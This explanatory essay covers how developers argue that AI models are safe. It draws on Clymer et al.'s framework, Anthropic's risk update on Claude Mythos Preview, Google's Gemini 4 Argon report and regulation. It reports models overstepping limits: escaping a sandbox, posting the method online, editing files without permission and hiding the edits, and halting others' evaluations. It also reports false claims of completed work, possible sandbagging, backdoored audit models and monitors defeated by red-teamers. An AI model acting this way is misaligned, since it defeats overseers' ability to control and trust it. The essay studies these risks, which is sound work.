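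Clymer and colleagues propose six steps for arguing that an AI system is safe to deploy. The developer describes the setting the system will run in and the whole system, including filters and human reviewers. It replaces the vague claim that the system "won't cause a catastrophe" with specific ones, such as that the model's weights won't leave the company's servers. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that companies allowed to retrain the model will keep to their terms. It then divides the system into parts, argues that no part could cause a catastrophe alone, and finally argues that the parts couldn't cause one together.

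The developer can also put a probability on each claim and combine these probabilities. Clymer and colleagues give a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the deployment period as an example of an acceptable limit, with lower limits for worse catastrophes.

They sort the arguments a developer might use into four types:

| Type | Claim | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting | Testers drew out its full ability and thought of nearly everything attackers would |
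| Control | The model couldn't cause the harm with the safeguards in place | Neither users nor the model can get round the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but reliably behaves well | Good behaviour in tests carries over to real use, even on rare inputs |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe | The advisers are honest and at least as reliable as human experts |

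Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability, then on the arguments further down the table as models become more capable. That shift has begun. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4, which took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. Anthropic could no longer rest its case on inability because, according to Bowman, current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things" if they weren't monitored.

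Clymer and colleagues also rate examples of each type of argument on practicality, maximum strength and scalability. Practicality is whether a developer could make the argument soon or would first need a research breakthrough. Maximum strength is the most confidence the argument could give, and scalability is how well it would work for very powerful AI. Monitoring, externalised reasoning (the model has to think in readable text to do hard tasks) and testbeds (trials of a safety method on comparable AI systems) score best overall, but no argument gets full marks on all three measures.

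These ratings are judgements from March 2024, and they give only the maximum strength each type of argument could have. A developer could choose a highly rated argument and still make it badly, for example by relying on a monitor it had never tested against a skilled attacker.

### One weak premise

Suppose the hypothetical developer argues that its model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon. In Clymer and colleagues' outline, this inability argument has six premises: (1) a red team has found the ways an amateur might succeed; (2) a model that fails the test tasks couldn't help with any of those ways; (3) the developer's model fails the tasks, even after extra training on them; (4) that training reliably brings out what the model can do; (5) the model won't gain the ability after release; and (6) the red team is nearly as good as real attackers at finding new approaches.

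The 300 biology questions support only the premise that the model fails the tasks. Asking 3,000 would strengthen that premise but not the other five.

Suppose that each premise is 99% likely to be true, independently of the others, and that there is a 1% chance of catastrophe if any of them is false. The probability that all six hold is about 94%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 0.06%, which is within the 0.1% limit. If the developer is only 70% sure that its red team is as good as real attackers, the chance of catastrophe rises to about 0.33%, more than three times the limit. Proving the other five premises would lower it only to 0.3%.

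If a premise is false, the model may still be safe, but the tests no longer show that it is, and the developer is back to whatever it believed before testing.

### Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) is one of the most detailed public attempts to combine partial evidence about a single model. It assesses the risk that Claude Mythos Preview, while working inside a company, could tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. It does not cover deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic concludes that the risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models".

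For harm to occur, the model has to attempt something harmful and the attempt has to succeed. Anthropic assesses the two separately and draws on several lines of evidence:

| Evidence | Main finding | Weight Anthropic gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | No sign of consistent hidden goals in wide use | Some, but less than before, because the jump in ability was larger |
| Checks on training | A monitor caught about 90% of test cases in which a model cheated to get a high score | Moderately strong |
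| Tests of covert ability | The model rarely completed a secret side task unnoticed | Moderately strong |
| Alignment audit and trial use by staff | No consistent hidden goals, but occasional reckless shortcuts | Moderate confidence that the model wouldn't attempt the harms |
| Monitoring of use inside the company | Probably reveals flagrant misbehaviour, with known gaps | Weak to moderate, depending on the pathway |
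| Security and other blocking measures | Make some attacks harder | Mostly weak |

Anthropic then applies this evidence to six pathways, such as poisoning the training data of future models or copying the model's own weights to an outside server. It lists 21 mitigating factors across the six pathways and rates 11 moderate, 10 weak and none strong.

Many of these factors depend on the same premise, that Mythos Preview is bad at acting covertly, so they could fail together. The audit relies on it because investigators would notice a model's hidden goals only if the model let something slip. Monitoring relies on it too. When a staff member of METR, the testing organisation, spent three weeks attacking the monitor, it caught almost none of the attempts that used the best strategy. Anthropic responds that Mythos Preview doesn't know about such gaps and can't practise exploiting them, but acknowledges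 that this is to a significant extent security by obscurity.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a shared premise can matter. Suppose the audit and monitoring both rely on the model being bad at acting covertly. If it is, there is a 2% chance that it has dangerous goals the audit missed and a 10% chance that monitoring would miss an attempt to act on them, which gives a combined risk of 0.2%. If the model is much better at hiding than the tests suggested, the chances are 20% and 80%, and the combined risk is 16%. If there is a 10% chance that the model is this good at hiding, the overall risk is about 1.8%. That is about nine times as high as 0.2%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the premise is false.

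Anthropic gives several reasons to doubt its own tests of covert ability. None of the tests matched the tasks a model would need to carry out on the six pathways. On one test, Mythos Preview finished a side task undetected in 3.8% of long-reasoning runs, up from about zero for earlier models. Claude Opus 4.6, an older and less capable model, was surprisingly better at keeping a password secret, and Anthropic can't rule out that Mythos Preview underperformed on purpose. In one transcript from another test, Mythos Preview deliberately submitted a worse answer to look less suspicious. An error also let the scoring software see the model's private reasoning in about 8% of training episodes, which could have taught the model to control what it wrote there.

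The tests may also have been unrealistically hard, because the instructions told the model its secret in writing. A model might find it easier to hide a goal of its own, so the results may understate its ability to act covertly. Given these doubts, Anthropic is right to claim only "moderate" confidence. The conclusion that the risk is "very low" also depends on a prior belief that this kind of training is unlikely to produce a model with hidden hostile goals.

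In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist made a similar point about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. Nostalgebraist strongly doubted that it was a deceptive model with bad aims, but based very little of that doubt on its system card, suggesting that the card would have looked much the same if a company had released such a model by mistake. The likelihood ratio would then be close to 1. With a ratio of 0.9, for example, a reader who began with a 2% probability that the model was deceptive would end at 1.8%.

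### Testing the audit itself

A developer can answer this criticism by running its audit on models it knows to be bad. Anthropic has done so several times, with models it trained or instructed to misbehave. In one exercise, an automated auditor working alone identified 7 of 10 models that had odd instructions. In another, a person working with an auditing agent found all three models trained to undermine the company and cleared both harmless ones.

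In the most recent exercise, the audit failed. Anthropic had trained a model to put flaws into code only after using the same memory file across several sessions. The auditors never created that situation, so they never saw the behaviour.

Other layers did catch the harmful behaviour. Monitoring of everyday use detected it, and the training monitor flagged the data that had produced it. Anthropic also points out that its staff don't currently use models in a way that would trigger it. This is reassuring for now, but a new tool with a shared memory file could quickly change how they use models, and nobody would treat installing one as a safety decision.

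These exercises are better evidence than another clean audit of Mythos Preview would be, because they measure how often the audit works. But the sample is small, and an audit that caught only 37% of bad models would still have a 5% chance of catching three out of three. Most of the planted models were also less capable than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says it extensively optimised only one of them to be hard to discover.

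### What a 24-hour test missed

Anthropic also put an early version of Mythos Preview through a new 24-hour test before staff could use it widely in tools that let it act on the company's computers (*System Card*, 2026). A small group ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They looked for hidden goals and deliberate underperformance, gave the model a week's worth of real coding requests, and pressed it to steal its own weights, which it refused to do.

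The testers found no consistent bad goals and recommended going ahead. But they noticed that the model was better than its predecessor at secret side tasks and sometimes claimed to have completed steps it hadn't. The company made the model available to staff on 24 February.

The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a closed environment and contact the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several public but obscure websites without being asked. Another time it used a security hole to edit files it had no permission to change, and kept the edits out of the change history. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it also shut down everyone else's similar evaluations. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them involving early versions.

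Anthropic gives three explanations for the miss. The worst behaviour was rare and arose in long working sessions, which are hard for the automated auditor to imitate. The small group of testers limited the range of situations covered. With only a day available, people concentrated on the most blatant failures.

More hours of testing alone would not have been enough, because the behaviour was so rare. Monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Even at one in a million, testers would need about 3 million independent transcripts to be fairly sure of seeing one, by the rule of three.

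Anthropic still thinks the check was worthwhile and plans to repeat it. That is defensible, because a model that readily tried to steal its own weights would presumably have failed, and a failure could have kept it out of the company's systems. But it would be a mistake to treat a pass as evidence about long, unsupervised work. Anthropic admits that it didn't know how much risk these versions posed when it first put them to use.

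Anthropic based its decision about public release on different evidence. It kept Mythos Preview from general use largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it to selected partners for defensive work. Its safety policy did not require this restriction. The restriction protected the public but did little to address the six pathways in the risk update, which all focus on what the model could do inside Anthropic.

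### Withholding Astra and releasing Gemini

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra needed a simpler argument. According to the Czech news report *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky* from iDNES.cz, the company stopped Astra at the last moment, and the model had gone beyond its instructions in tests. That problem was enough to justify the decision, so OpenAI didn't have to estimate how many others its tests had missed.

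Google's tests of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, couldn't exclude serious dangers, which made a release harder to justify. At the end of September, Google withheld the model from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It first gave access to a few cybersecurity companies and planned to widen access gradually.

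Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google writes that it can't rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching three of the company's thresholds. These cover help with major cyberattacks, dangerous biological information, and the ability to evade human oversight. The third is one of Google's new Tracked Capability Levels, which prompt an assessment and proportionate protections before a risk becomes critical, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

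In Clymer and colleagues' terms, Google could no longer argue inability (that the model can't cause these harms) and had to argue control (that safeguards would prevent them). The case for release then depends mainly on the safeguards, which Google describes as defence in depth. They include data filtering, several kinds of classifier, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and action against abusive accounts. But thezvi complains that Google keeps the details vague to protect trade secrets. Outsiders can therefore learn a lot about what the model can do but much less about the safeguards.

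thezvi also criticises Google for comparing Argon sometimes with one earlier Gemini model and sometimes with another, so that Argon always comes out ahead, most clearly on flattery of users. Google reports that attacks by its red team "satisfied required launch thresholds", but thezvi argues that readers can learn little from this without knowing the thresholds.

A broader worry is that all the leading developers now run many tests and then form an overall judgement. thezvi thinks this approach works in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. Even so, thezvi has found the three major developers' practical decisions reasonable so far.

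The two decisions also differ in what safeguards could fix. A filter can block a user who asks Gemini for help with an attack, but it is less useful when a customer has given a model access to its computers and the model exceeds its instructions during a legitimate task. So OpenAI's caution and Google's release could both be right, even if the two companies accept the same level of risk.

### The audit gap

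Regulators increasingly want outsiders to be able to check such arguments. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. They argue that many call for evidence of things that behavioural tests can't establish, such as the absence of hidden objectives. They use "audit gap" to mean the difference between the model access such evidence requires and the access independent evaluators normally get.

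How large the gap is depends on the claim:

| Claim about a model | Tests of behaviour | Evidence from inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Its bias or unreliability stays within set limits | Sufficient | Not needed |
| It has a certain capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| It has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| It doesn't deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

One argument against relying on test results is that a model that conceals an objective during testing can produce exactly the same record as a model without one. If the records are identical, the likelihood ratio is 1, and no amount of testing changes the odds that the model has a concealed objective.

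A clean evaluation record is some evidence against a hidden objective, because models so far have not been able to hide things perfectly. Anthropic found that none of its recent models could reliably keep a password secret through a long conversation with an investigator. A clean record would not be evidence if a model could hide perfectly, and it will become weaker evidence as models get better at hiding, so tests of concealment are particularly important to repeat.

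Seth and Sankarapu want legal texts to limit how much weight behavioural evidence can carry, and want evaluators to get access to a model's internal activity. They cite an experiment in which simple detectors, trained on that activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at those rates, if one response in 10,000 were deceptive, the detectors would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. Seth and Sankarapu also say that the study of models' internals isn't yet mature enough to close the gap left by behavioural evidence.

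### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, record and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act mostly requires providers to carry out certain work. It sets no maximum probability of catastrophe and doesn't ask providers to prove that a model has no hidden aims. A provider could comply with good tests, honest documents and a reasonable plan without establishing whether its model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

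Seth and Sankarapu distinguish between complying with a law's wording and letting an outsider verify the claim behind it. They judge that independent evaluators could partly check the evidence Article 55 calls for if providers gave them structured access. They rate California's SB-53 worse because checking its claims about catastrophic risk would require access that evaluators don't have. But their main table lists behaviour and documents as the evidence for both laws, so the difference in rating depends on how they read each law's claims. They rate Singapore's AI Verify programme highest, largely because much of what it requires can be split into narrow properties that ordinary tests can measure.

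### Who has to prove what

When evidence is weak, the release decision depends heavily on who has to prove their case, so people who agree on every test result can still want opposite decisions. Suppose everyone starts with a 1% probability that a model has dangerous hidden aims, and the tests halve the odds, which leaves about 0.5%. The developer can't release the model if it must show that the probability is below 0.1%, but critics can't stop the release if they must show that it is above 5%.

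In a safety case, the developer has to argue that its model is safe, and an evaluator judges the argument. The burden is on the developer mainly because it knows the most about the model and profits from releasing it. It can also run tests that nobody else can. If outsiders had to prove danger, a developer could improve its chances of release by testing less.

Opponents of a strict burden of proof argue that no developer can prove with today's methods that a model has no hidden aim, so the burden would effectively ban capable models, including those that help defenders find software flaws. Supporters can answer that a ban is right when the possible harm is large enough and nobody can measure the risk.

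California's SB-1047 bill would have required an independent party to judge whether a model was safe, required a way to shut the model down, and imposed civil penalties. After a veto, the state adopted SB-53, which relies on disclosure and prompt reporting of incidents. Industry welcomed the flexibility, according to Seth and Sankarapu. Such rules leave much of the work of finding problems to the people who read the disclosures.

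Release decisions also depend on what a developer is allowed to compare its model's risk with. If it only has to show that its model adds little to the risk from existing rival models, every company could pass while the total risk stayed high. Anthropic says its conclusion about Mythos Preview holds whether or not the model is compared with its rivals, and would still hold if the whole industry had similar models and precautions.

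Clymer and colleagues suggest that evaluators should read a "risk case" alongside each safety case, so that they see arguments on both sides. Before staff began using Mythos Preview, someone assigned to argue that it was dangerous might have asked how a one-day test could reveal what the model would do in a long session. Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to keep checking after a release and to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the safety case. The developer would then have to defend its case again whenever monitoring found something that the tests had missed.
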